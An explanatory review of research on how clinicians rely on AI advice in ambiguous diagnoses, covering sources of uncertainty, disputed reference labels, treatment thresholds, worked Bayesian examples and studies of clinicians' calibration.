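# Clinicians' reliance on AI in ambiguous cases

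## What makes a case ambiguous, and for whom

Clinicians who are unsure what is wrong with a patient, or how to treat it, have long asked colleagues for a second opinion. Many now also ask an AI system, such as a program that estimates the likelihood of disease from a scan or a chatbot that answers typed questions. Unsure clinicians have the most to gain from good advice, but they also find it hard to notice when the advice is wrong. Researchers therefore study how much AI advice influences clinicians' final decisions and whether it improves or worsens them.

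Suppose a chest X-ray shows a faint white patch, or opacity, over one lung. It could be a small nodule (possibly an early cancer), the start of pneumonia, or only the overlapping shadows of a rib and a blood vessel. The radiologist has looked twice and still cannot tell which. An AI program puts the chance of a nodule at 55%. How much weight the radiologist should give that estimate depends on why they are unsure.

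A case is ambiguous when the available information does not clearly settle the diagnosis or the treatment. This can happen in different ways even within one task. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays and looked at why they disagreed. Sometimes one reader had not seen what another saw. Sometimes they all saw a subtle density but disagreed over whether it was real or important. Sometimes the opacity was plain to everyone, but they disagreed over whether it was infection or fluid. Nodules caused all three problems at once.

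### Four sources of ambiguity

Some cases are ambiguous only because the person looking at them lacks knowledge or skill that others have. The systematic review *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* describes diagnostic uncertainty as partly a perception, which varies with a clinician's training, past experience and tolerance of risk. In the X-ray study by Duggan and colleagues, for example, individual readers missed subtle rib fractures but quickly accepted them once a colleague pointed them out. An AI system can also point out what a reader missed, and advice has the most to add in cases like these. But a clinician who lacks the knowledge may also be unable to check the advice, unless it comes with something checkable, such as the fracture's location.

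In other cases, the information that could settle the matter is missing. A frontal X-ray flattens the chest into one plane, and a CT scan or an old X-ray from another hospital might show whether the faint patch is a nodule. An AI system working from the same image lacks that information too, but it can give a better estimate from what is there and name the test most likely to settle the question. In a study of memory clinics, *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia*, one doctor told a patient that "we have too little information yet to determine what is going on". About half of the doctors' expressions of uncertainty concerned the future course of the illness, which no test available today would have settled.

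Qualified experts may also disagree when they have the same complete information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, cells that look abnormal but are not cancer. Most diagnostic AI learns from labels that experts wrote, so its output on a contested case is at best a prediction of how experts would judge it. That is still useful to a clinician who did not know that experts were divided, but it does not establish which of them are right. A system trained on patients' later outcomes could in principle be more accurate than the majority of experts.

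Finally, the facts can be clear while the choice depends on what the patient values. *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education*, an essay on teaching doctors to handle uncertainty, calls this therapeutic uncertainty, where several reasonable options differ in risks, benefits and "value implications". For example, of two well-informed men with small, slow-growing prostate cancers, one may choose surgery and the other regular monitoring. AI advice can set out the likely results of each option. But a recommendation to operate, given alone, includes a judgement about how much incontinence is worth a small reduction in the risk of death, which the patient should make.

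Real cases mix these sources of ambiguity, and it is not obvious how much each contributes. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure part of this with HealthBench, a dataset in which physicians grade language models' answers to health questions. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of the gradings where the question lacked context or was unclear. Where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, they disagreed on 13.4%, practically the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. These physicians therefore disagreed more over gaps in the information, which someone can often fill, than over unsettled medicine. However, they were grading answers, not treating patients, and may easily agree that a cautious answer to an unsettled question is good. The categories also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

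Some of the medical literature uses "ambiguity" more narrowly. In a 2011 taxonomy by Han and colleagues, summarised in *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents*, the word refers only to imprecision about a probability, so a known 50% risk involves uncertainty but not ambiguity. Han and colleagues also separate the clinician's uncertainty from the patient's, since either can be unsure when the other is not.

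### Two kinds of AI support

A classifier takes a fixed kind of input, such as an X-ray, and returns a probability for each item on a fixed list. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describes an experiment with 227 radiologists and a classifier trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays. The classifier used only the image to estimate the probability of each of several chest conditions. A radiologist may also have the patient's symptoms, vital signs and blood tests. Researchers call such facts contextual information when the clinician has them and the AI does not.

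A clinician can describe the history to a language model, ask what else might explain it, and ask which finding would change the answer. The reply may include a possibility nobody had considered, and it can include a question for the clinician. But the model has only the information the clinician types or uploads, and its output often expresses confidence in words instead of a number. Doctors already use these tools widely. In a survey of more than 1,000 physicians that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, 45% used OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, and 15.6% used ChatGPT for clinical queries.

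Classifiers and language models help with different sources of ambiguity. A classifier can catch a fracture that a tired clinician missed, but it can't find out what a patient with prostate cancer cares about. A language model can at least prompt the clinician to ask him.

### When each side is sure or unsure

Both the clinician and the AI can be more or less sure, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates them with invented chest X-rays.

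| | AI sure | AI unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician sure** | The radiologist sees a large collapsed lung, and the classifier gives it 98%. The advice changes nothing. | The classifier gives a shadow a 50% chance of being a nodule. The radiologist knows that it is a scar from an old operation. |
| **Clinician unsure** | A junior doctor hesitates over a thin line on a rib. The classifier marks a fracture there at 95%. | The radiologist cannot tell whether the faint patch is a nodule, and the classifier gives it 55%. |

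A confident clinician can disagree with a high-confidence AI prediction, and then at least one of them is wrong. The junior doctor with the rib has the most to gain from the AI's 95%, but also the most to lose if it is mistaken. The radiologist who recognises the scar has little to gain from a 50%, and might start to doubt a correct reading because of it. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, advice helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident.

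An AI's second opinion is less useful if the AI fails on the same cases as the clinician. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, tested whether this happens with magnified photographs of skin lesions. They trained five types of image classifier and found 823 images that all of them got wrong. Random errors would have produced about three at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every classifier had got right, without seeing any AI output. Their diagnoses matched the label 29.6% of the time on the difficult images and 66.2% on the others. They also agreed less with one another on the difficult images.

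Cino and colleagues found that many of the images that classifiers got wrong were also hard for people. Wrong labels probably do not explain this overlap, because biopsies had confirmed the labels of 245 of the 254 difficult images whose label origin could be traced. Blurred pictures explain some of it. The study does not show that the AI's stated confidence would have warned anyone about these cases, because the researchers picked images that the classifiers got wrong, and a classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

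### Confidence and reliance in plain words

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 100 X-rays a 70% chance of showing pneumonia, about 70 of them will show it. The same test applies to a doctor who says "I'm 70% sure". Calibration alone does not make advice useful. A program that gave every patient the average rate of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help a doctor judge which patients were more likely to have it.

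Reliance is the degree to which a clinician's final decision depends on the AI's advice. In their review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record, from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a system and follow it anyway because there is nobody else to ask.

Suppose the radiologist decides that the faint patch is not a nodule, and the AI then classifies it as one. Switching to "nodule" is deference, whether or not the AI is right. If there is no nodule, the switch is also overreliance, which means following wrong advice. If there is a nodule and the radiologist sticks to "no nodule", that is underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and keeping one's own judgement when the advice is wrong.

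Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of reliance, because a radiologist might have given the same answer without it. Many studies therefore record one answer before the AI's advice and another after it. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but 20 of them tested novices, so the findings may not apply to experienced clinicians.

### Where the "right answer" comes from

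A study can identify deference without knowing who was right, but to assess overreliance, underreliance or calibration it needs a reference standard. This is the answer it scores each decision against. Many papers call it "ground truth", but Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, notes that current reporting guidance prefers "reference standard" wherever the labels can be uncertain.

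The most solid standards for a correct diagnosis come from pathology or follow-up. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a study of mammograms from 220 women, pathology confirmed the cancers, and a normal two-year follow-up confirmed that the rest were cancer-free. Such evidence is often unavailable. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, doctors order it only for some patients, partly on the radiologist's own recommendation. Researchers then rely on a panel of experts instead. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a 2026 study of heart tracings, used the answer that at least three of five emergency specialists gave.

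A panel's majority vote is less reliable on ambiguous cases, where it is most needed, than on clear ones. Duggan and colleagues split their radiologists into two panels, had three readers from each panel read every X-ray, and compared the two majority votes on a scale from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.66 for an enlarged heart, but 0.37 for nodules and 0.30 for fluid in the lungs. Letting the readers discuss their disagreements raised agreement to 0.44 for fluid but did not raise it for nodules. In one case of a suspected collapsed lung, the two panels reached opposite conclusions after discussion.

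If 60% of all qualified radiologists would call a faint patch a nodule, a typical panel of five would split three to two, and the dataset would list the patch as "nodule", as it would after a unanimous vote. But a second panel of five, also drawn at random, would decide "no nodule" about 32% of the time. If 90% of radiologists would call it a nodule, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

A radiologist who says "no nodule" is marked wrong against that label, although two of the five panellists agree. If the AI says "nodule" and the radiologist switches, the study counts the switch as appropriate reliance. If one of the other three panellists had voted differently, the same switch would count as overreliance. On patches like this one, a new expert from the same pool would match the majority label of a randomly drawn panel only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. *The Illusion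 of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score the same as a random labeller.

Calibration has the same problem, since majority labels contain no signal that would make a classifier tuned to them less confident when experts split three to two than when they all agree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulated nine dermatologists' opinions for each skin image. For one classifier, the average calibration error was 18.7% after a standard correction and 9.3% with a method that accounted for disagreement.

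Researchers can keep the disagreement in the data instead. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, describe a skin lesion that six dermatologists could not agree on. One named only melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Two ranked hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, above melanoma, and another ranked the two as equally likely. Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with a range of plausible answers, weighted by the experts' rankings. At least a quarter of the images in their dataset had seriously uncertain labels, and a classifier's measured accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible answers they scored it against. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that scoring models against probabilities often changes which one ranks best.

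Whether AI advice appears to help people can also depend on which reference labels are used to score their answers. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect classifier that was right on 70% of them. Against the public database's labels, the students' accuracy rose clearly with AI, from 60.4% to 65.3%. A panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images and called 23 of them indeterminate. Against the panel's grades for the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%. This increase was not distinguishable from chance in the main analysis, although two secondary tests did find a small gain.

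Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 indeterminate images, where the advice had moved students towards the database's label even though the panel thought no definite label was justified. When the researchers put those images back and counted them all as healthy, or all as arthritic, the main analysis again found no clear benefit. The students were not clinicians, and the new panel's labels are not definitive either, because its members agreed poorly before they discussed the cases. The study cannot show which set of labels is more accurate.

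Measured overreliance depends heavily on which labels are treated as correct. It fell from 15.6% of decisions under the database labels to 7.8% under the panel's. Part of the fall came from dropping the indeterminate images, and the rest came from five knees that the database listed as healthy but the panel judged arthritic. The AI had classified three of these knees as arthritic, so 101 decisions to agree with it changed from overreliance to appropriate reliance. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 decisions changed from appropriate reliance to overreliance.

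## Why advice is worth most near the treatment threshold

These studies count correct answers, which treats every error as equally bad, but some errors can harm patients much more than others. An unnecessary course of antibiotics rarely does lasting harm, while untreated pneumonia can kill. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis therefore needs to know both how likely the disease is and how likely it has to be before treatment is worthwhile.

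### The treatment threshold

Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, gave the second question a numerical answer in 1975. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter in a guide to assessing diagnostic technology, sets out their method. Call the probability of disease p. If the doctor treats, the possible error is a false positive, which means treating a healthy patient, and its probability is 1 − p. If the doctor does not treat, the possible error is a false negative, which means leaving a sick patient untreated, and its probability is p. The expected cost of treating is then (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive, and the expected cost of not treating is p × the cost of a false negative. The two are equal when

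p = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating a patient has a lower expected loss than not treating. The loss can be years of life, suffering or money, as long as false positives and false negatives are measured in the same unit. The loss from a false negative is the benefit that a sick patient would have had from treatment.

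If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, it falls to 0.1. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* suggests that the threshold for treating pneumonia with antibiotics may be below 0.1. It also describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye needed for the definitive scan. Many physicians would give them blood thinners at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot, which implies that they consider a missed clot 9 to 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. At the other extreme, doctors want to be almost certain before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, an example given in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*.

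The threshold also varies between patients with the same suspected disease. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, so the threshold is lower. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, also account for the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment. If a drug seriously harms 2% of everyone who takes it and prevents equally serious harm in 10% of those who have the disease, the threshold is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, for a patient who minds both harms equally. For a patient who minds the drug's harms twice as much as the disease's, it is 40%. If an AI system estimates a 30% chance of disease, only the first patient should take the drug.

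### When advice can change the decision

If a doctor would do the same thing whatever the AI's answer, the answer doesn't help with that decision, however accurate it is. Allenbrand (2026), in *DECIDE-Lab*, similarly proves that a laboratory test has positive value only if at least one possible result would change the action. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of a man with typical angina, a chest pain closely linked to exertion, who has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test would raise this to 98% and a normal one would lower it to 76%. Most physicians would start medical treatment at well below 76%, so neither result would affect whether they treat him.

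The same reasoning applies to advice from an AI. Suppose the two errors are equally harmful, so that the threshold is 0.5. Suppose also that the AI answers only yes or no, is right 80% of the time whether or not the patient has the disease, and makes errors unrelated to anything the clinician already knows. The table shows how a clinician should revise the probability of disease after each answer, and how often the better decision would still be wrong.

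| Clinician's probability of disease | After the AI's "yes" | After the AI's "no" | Expected error without advice | Expected error with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a probability of 0.5, a clinician without advice would be wrong half the time whether they treated or not. With the advice, they treat after a "yes" and not after a "no", so they are wrong only when the AI is, 20% of the time. At 0.3, a clinician without advice would not treat, and would be wrong 30% of the time. A "yes" from the AI raises the probability to 0.63, enough for the clinician to treat, so the advice again reduces the error to 20%.

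When the starting probability is 0.1, a "yes" from the AI raises it only to 0.31, and the clinician should still not treat. The advice should not change the decision at any starting probability below 0.2 or above 0.8, and it can do harm there if the clinician simply follows it. A clinician who always followed the AI would be wrong 20% of the time at every starting probability, while one who starts at 0.1 and decides without it would be wrong 10% of the time.

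Pauker and Kassirer derived limits of this kind in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, show how a test's costs and harms narrow this range. AI advice may cost almost nothing to produce, but reading and checking it takes a clinician's time. If that effort were a twentieth as bad as a wrong decision, the useful range in the example would shrink from 0.2–0.8 to 0.25–0.75.

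Böttcher and Felder also show that a test is most valuable at the treatment threshold, which may not be where the clinician is most unsure of the diagnosis. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the threshold is 0.1, and the same AI is useful only when the probability of disease is between about 0.03 and 0.31. A clinician who puts that probability at 0.5 is as unsure of the diagnosis as possible, but a "no" from the AI would lower it only to 0.2, which is still above the threshold, so the patient should be treated either way.

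### What the AI needs to be useful on borderline cases

The example assumes that the AI is equally accurate on every patient. If it is right only 60% of the time on borderline cases, advice at a probability of 0.5 lowers the expected error from 0.5 to 0.4, a gain of 0.1 instead of 0.3. An AI with 80% accuracy provides the same gain at a probability of 0.3. If the AI is right only 50% of the time on borderline cases, the gain is zero.

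An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance on borderline cases. If a quarter of cases are borderline, an AI that is right on 90% of clear cases and 50% of borderline ones has an overall accuracy of 80%, but it would be useless to a clinician with a borderline patient. The skin images that both the classifiers and the dermatologists got wrong in the study by Cino and colleagues suggest that this is a realistic concern. A hospital that buys an AI system for help with borderline cases would need to know its accuracy on those cases.

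The AI must also add information that the clinician lacks. An AI system might correctly classify 80% of all chest X-rays by recognising the same features as the radiologist. But those features don't settle the diagnosis in the X-rays that the radiologist considers fifty-fifty, so the AI may do no better than chance on them. Its value therefore depends on its accuracy among patients who look equally uncertain to the clinician. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* explains that researchers can check this for two tests in a row by measuring the second test's accuracy separately in patients who were positive and negative on the first. It warns that researchers seldom take this step.

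Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a rare disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, it rises to 83.1%. But if the AI only repeats the doctor's reasoning, the chance stays at 6.5%. With a treatment threshold of 50%, the doctor should treat the patient if the errors are unrelated, but not if the AI is repeating the doctor.

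Some evidence suggests that AI can add information to expert readings. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on the same database of chest X-rays. The models and the reports each contained useful diagnostic information that the other lacked, and this was true for all five models. These results estimate what an ideal user could gain from both sources across the whole dataset. They do not show that the models add as much on borderline X-rays, or that a real radiologist would gain anything.

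A real radiologist would gain only by giving the advice the right weight. In the worked example, a clinician at 0.3 who ignores the AI misses an improvement, and one at 0.1 who follows it makes more errors than before. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave AI predictions the wrong weight and misjudged how much those predictions overlapped with their own judgement.

### The toss-up objection

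Concentrating advice on borderline cases can seem a waste of effort, because every decision exactly at the treatment threshold is by definition a "toss-up". Kassirer and Pauker wrote about toss-ups in 1981, and Richardson and Detsky, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, describe them as decisions where the options come out equally good or equally bad. They mention an analysis of single lung nodules, which found that the choice of strategy made little difference to life expectancy.

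At the treatment threshold, treating and not treating are equally good on average across patients whom the doctor can't yet tell apart, but for each patient one choice is right and the other is wrong. Suppose 100 patients each have a 50% chance of disease, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Treating all of them leads to 50 errors, and so does treating none. If an AI is right 80% of the time, treating only the patients it classifies as ill reduces the number of errors to 20.

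*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* proves a general version of this reply. Under broad conditions, a source of information is most valuable when the decision maker is indifferent between the options, and becomes less valuable the more strongly they already prefer one. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, explain that this is because even a little information can change the choice at a point of indifference. In the worked example, an AI that is right 51% of the time would slightly help a clinician at 0.5, but it would have to be right more than 70% of the time to help a clinician at 0.3.

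The objection holds where no available information could separate the patients. If the AI is no better than chance on these cases and no further test exists, the doctor can reasonably pick either option. The objection also holds where little is at stake. In Böttcher and Felder's formula, the value of a test at the threshold is proportional to the benefit of treating a sick patient. If treatment makes almost no difference even to people who have the disease, a perfect diagnosis is worth almost nothing. And if two drugs work equally well in every patient, advice about which works better has no value.

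### When the patient's values decide

Some close decisions depend less on the diagnosis than on what the patient cares about. Richardson and Detsky discuss a 1989 analysis of warfarin, a blood thinner, for people whose hearts are enlarged and weak. Warfarin prevents dangerous clots but can cause serious bleeding. For 55-year-olds, the analysis found that it added an average of 115 quality-adjusted days of life. The figures are old, and there were no randomised trials for this use, but the example shows how a patient's values can decide whether to treat.

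The analysis assumed that taking warfarin did not bother patients at all, but the drug requires regular monitoring, and some people find it inconvenient or worrying. Taking and not taking warfarin are equally good when a patient values a year on the drug as much as about 11 months (92% of a year) without it. If the patient values the year on warfarin less than that, not taking it becomes the better choice. For patients who do not mind taking it, the yearly risk of major bleeding would have to rise from the assumed 4.5% to 15% before the recommendation changed.

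If an AI revised such a patient's bleeding risk from 4.5% to 6%, the decision would therefore not change, but it might if the doctor learned that the patient dreads every blood test. An AI could help by calculating the 92% figure and pointing out that the choice depends on how much the patient minds taking warfarin. If it simply recommended the drug, the doctor might never notice the assumption that taking it is no burden.

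Few patients could say whether their own figure is 90% or 95%. Richardson and Detsky suggest that doctors ask in ordinary terms, such as how the patient feels about regular monitoring or how devastating a disabling stroke would be. If the options are still close after that, more advice about the diagnosis will not settle the choice, and the patient can reasonably choose either one.

### When the AI helps, harms or does better alone

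The worked example assumed a clinician who weighs advice perfectly, but Amin and colleagues examine what happens when the clinician weighs it imperfectly. Their Bayesian model treats decisions as based on probabilities that people revise as evidence arrives. In this model, the effect of AI assistance is the improvement that a perfect user would get from the AI's extra information, minus the loss from using it imperfectly.

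Amin and colleagues distinguish four situations. In augmentation, the clinician does better with the AI than without it, and in impairment, the clinician does worse. Complementarity is more demanding than augmentation because the assisted clinician must outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. In automation, the AI alone does best. These situations can overlap. For example, an AI may improve a clinician's decisions and still do better by itself.

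Amin and colleagues work out when each situation arises by treating the clinician's and the AI's knowledge as collections of many small pieces of evidence. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the clinician already has. The clinician in the model knows how reliable each source is but does not notice the overlap, so counts the shared evidence twice. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. It is a form of signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it rests partly on what the clinician has already seen.

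The table applies their formulas to a case where the overlap is two thirds and the clinician's evidence about the patient is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, such as how common the condition is. The error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth.

| AI's evidence compared with the clinician's | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Best option |
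|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as informative | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | Clinician alone |
| Equally informative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Clinician with AI |
| A quarter more informative | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | AI alone |

The weakest AI makes the clinician's estimates worse, although a third of its evidence is new. A perfect user would reduce the error by 0.017 with its help, but counting the shared evidence twice adds 0.024. The middle row shows complementarity, where the clinician and AI together do better than either alone. In the last row, the AI still improves the clinician's estimates, which is augmentation, but the AI alone does better than the two together.

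If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the clinician's, even a weak AI helps. If the overlap is very high (above three quarters in this example), the assisted clinician is never the best option, and either the clinician or the AI should decide alone, whichever has better evidence. Advice could easily impair decisions about borderline X-rays. If the radiologist and the AI are both judging the same faint patch, the overlap is high, and if the AI is also bad at judging it, showing the advice could be worse than withholding it.

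Making the AI more accurate does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If a new version draws more evidence from the same kinds of sources, then under the model about the same share of that evidence will be familiar to the clinician. Amin and colleagues suggest instead training AI systems to predict what clinicians miss. New kinds of data could also reduce the overlap, since access to old scans from other hospitals might give an AI information about the patch that the radiologist doesn't have.

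The framework is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real clinical work to future studies. It also models estimates of a quantity and has no treatment threshold, so its error figures cannot be compared with those in the yes-or-no example. Real clinicians do not know exactly how reliable an AI is, and they may give it too little weight even when they overlook the overlap.

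Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. In their model, a clinician who combined the evidence perfectly would always add something. The model also allows for facts that only the clinician can observe, such as how ill the patient looks in the room. If these matter enough, the AI may never become accurate enough to do better without the clinician.

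## Whether clinicians know when they are unsure

In the worked example, the clinician's starting probability was correct, but clinicians can misjudge it. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of disease at 10% when 30% of such patients have it. The advice in that example would prevent errors if the chance were 30%, but not if it were 10%. The doctor therefore sees no reason to ask for it, and would leave the patient untreated even if the answer were "yes". Clinicians who seek help only when they feel unsure need to recognise when they should be unsure.

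### How researchers measure clinicians' calibration

To measure calibration, researchers usually ask clinicians to rate their confidence in each diagnosis. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 33 of which analysed calibration. Some studies subtract average accuracy from average confidence. Others measure resolution, the difference between a clinician's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Others correlate confidence with accuracy.

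These methods can give different results for the same person. In the invented example below, two doctors each make 50 diagnoses with 70% confidence and 50 with 90% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Doctor A's diagnoses that were right | Doctor B's diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Average: 80% | 65% | 80% |

Doctor A's average confidence exceeds their accuracy by 15 percentage points, while Doctor B's matches exactly. But Doctor A is better at knowing when to ask for help. If both doctors sought advice on every diagnosis they were only 70% sure of, Doctor A would get advice on 25 of their 35 errors and Doctor B on 10 of their 20, which is no better than Doctor B would do by choosing half the cases at random.

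### Confidence on easy and hard cases

Meyer and colleagues (2013) ran the best-known experiment on this question, which *Bold and Wrong* discusses with Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers. They gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder, in stages from the patient's history to the test results. After each stage, the physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. A rating of 6.4 is very high for people who were nearly always wrong, although it is not the same as a stated probability of 64%.

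Other studies have found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, median confidence was 8 out of 10 for both correct and incorrect diagnoses. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, 54% of participants were right about one case and 35% about another, yet they were slightly more confident about the second.

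Experiments like these may exaggerate overconfidence. Confidence that is justified for a doctor's everyday patients will look too high if researchers pick unusually misleading cases, and Meyer and colleagues used only four cases. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, tried to avoid this problem by using 60 realistic descriptions of patients with headaches. They asked 52 emergency physicians, general practitioners and neurologists in France whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. The physicians rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

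The physicians were right 78.6% of the time, and their average confidence was 87.5%, so they were still overconfident, but not wildly. Their confidence gave some indication of which answers were wrong, since the typical physician was 4 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. But that difference is small, and when physicians wrongly decided that an urgent case could wait, their average confidence was about 84%.

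The physicians were no better than Meyer's at noticing which cases were hard. Half of the descriptions contained at least one "red flag", a warning sign such as fever or a stiff neck that guidelines treat as a reason for urgent investigation. About 87% of the physicians were right on a typical case with no red flags or with two or more, but only 58% were right on a typical case with one. Cases with one red flag are probably the most ambiguous in the set, and some of the errors on them may be reasonable disagreements with the guidelines, but the physicians' confidence on these cases did not differ detectably from their confidence on the others.

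Even experienced clinicians do not reliably know when they are unsure. Aiyer and colleagues found that experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence, but found little evidence of good calibration at any level of experience. One possible reason is that clinicians seldom learn which of their diagnoses were wrong, as *Impact of performance and information feedback* notes.

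Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether feedback helps trainees judge their own accuracy. They gave 12 difficult written cases to 69 trainee general practitioners and showed about half of the trainees the correct diagnosis after each case. The feedback did not bring the trainees' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. It made them less confident in their correct diagnoses, but not detectably less confident in their wrong ones. Seeing how often they were wrong may have made them more cautious about everything. An earlier study found that similar feedback helped, but its cases were easy.

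Most of this research uses written cases, and clinicians may feel differently with a patient in front of them. Aiyer and colleagues mention a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

### Which radiologists gained most from AI

Calibration may also affect how well people use the advice they receive. Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this with people recruited online, who estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. The researchers measured each participant's unaided accuracy and calibration, and randomly assigned some participants to receive an AI's help with a separate set of photographs. People who were less accurate on their own gained more from the AI. Among people of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more.

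Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among professionals. Martin, one of Caplin's co-authors, used public data from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The data cover 227 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 possible findings for each X-ray, such as pneumonia or a rib fracture. The radiologists had estimated the probability of each finding with and without a classifier's predictions.

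Martin counted any probability above 50% as a "yes", converted the average estimate of five expert radiologists in the same way, and compared the two. A radiologist's ability was the share of their unaided decisions that matched the experts'. Their confidence was the probability they gave to their own answer, so a radiologist who put pneumonia at 20% was 80% confident in "no". A smaller gap between average confidence and accuracy gave a better calibration score.

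A radiologist who happens to do badly on one X-ray without AI will look less able and also appear to improve a lot with AI. To reduce this problem, Martin measured the improvement on one patient at a time and calculated the radiologist's ability and calibration from all their other patients.

On average, the radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. Lower ability and better calibration both predicted a larger gain:

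- Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more.
- Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more, which is nearly as much as the average gain from AI.

For 159 of the radiologists, the experiment compared accuracy with and without AI on different patients. The other 68 judged the same patients both ways, and the results for those 68 alone were similar.

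Calibration alone had almost no association with the gain, and the association for accuracy alone fell just short of statistical significance. Judging from the numbers, the more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated. These radiologists may have used the advice more sensibly, but they had fewer errors for it to correct, so each association partly masked the other.

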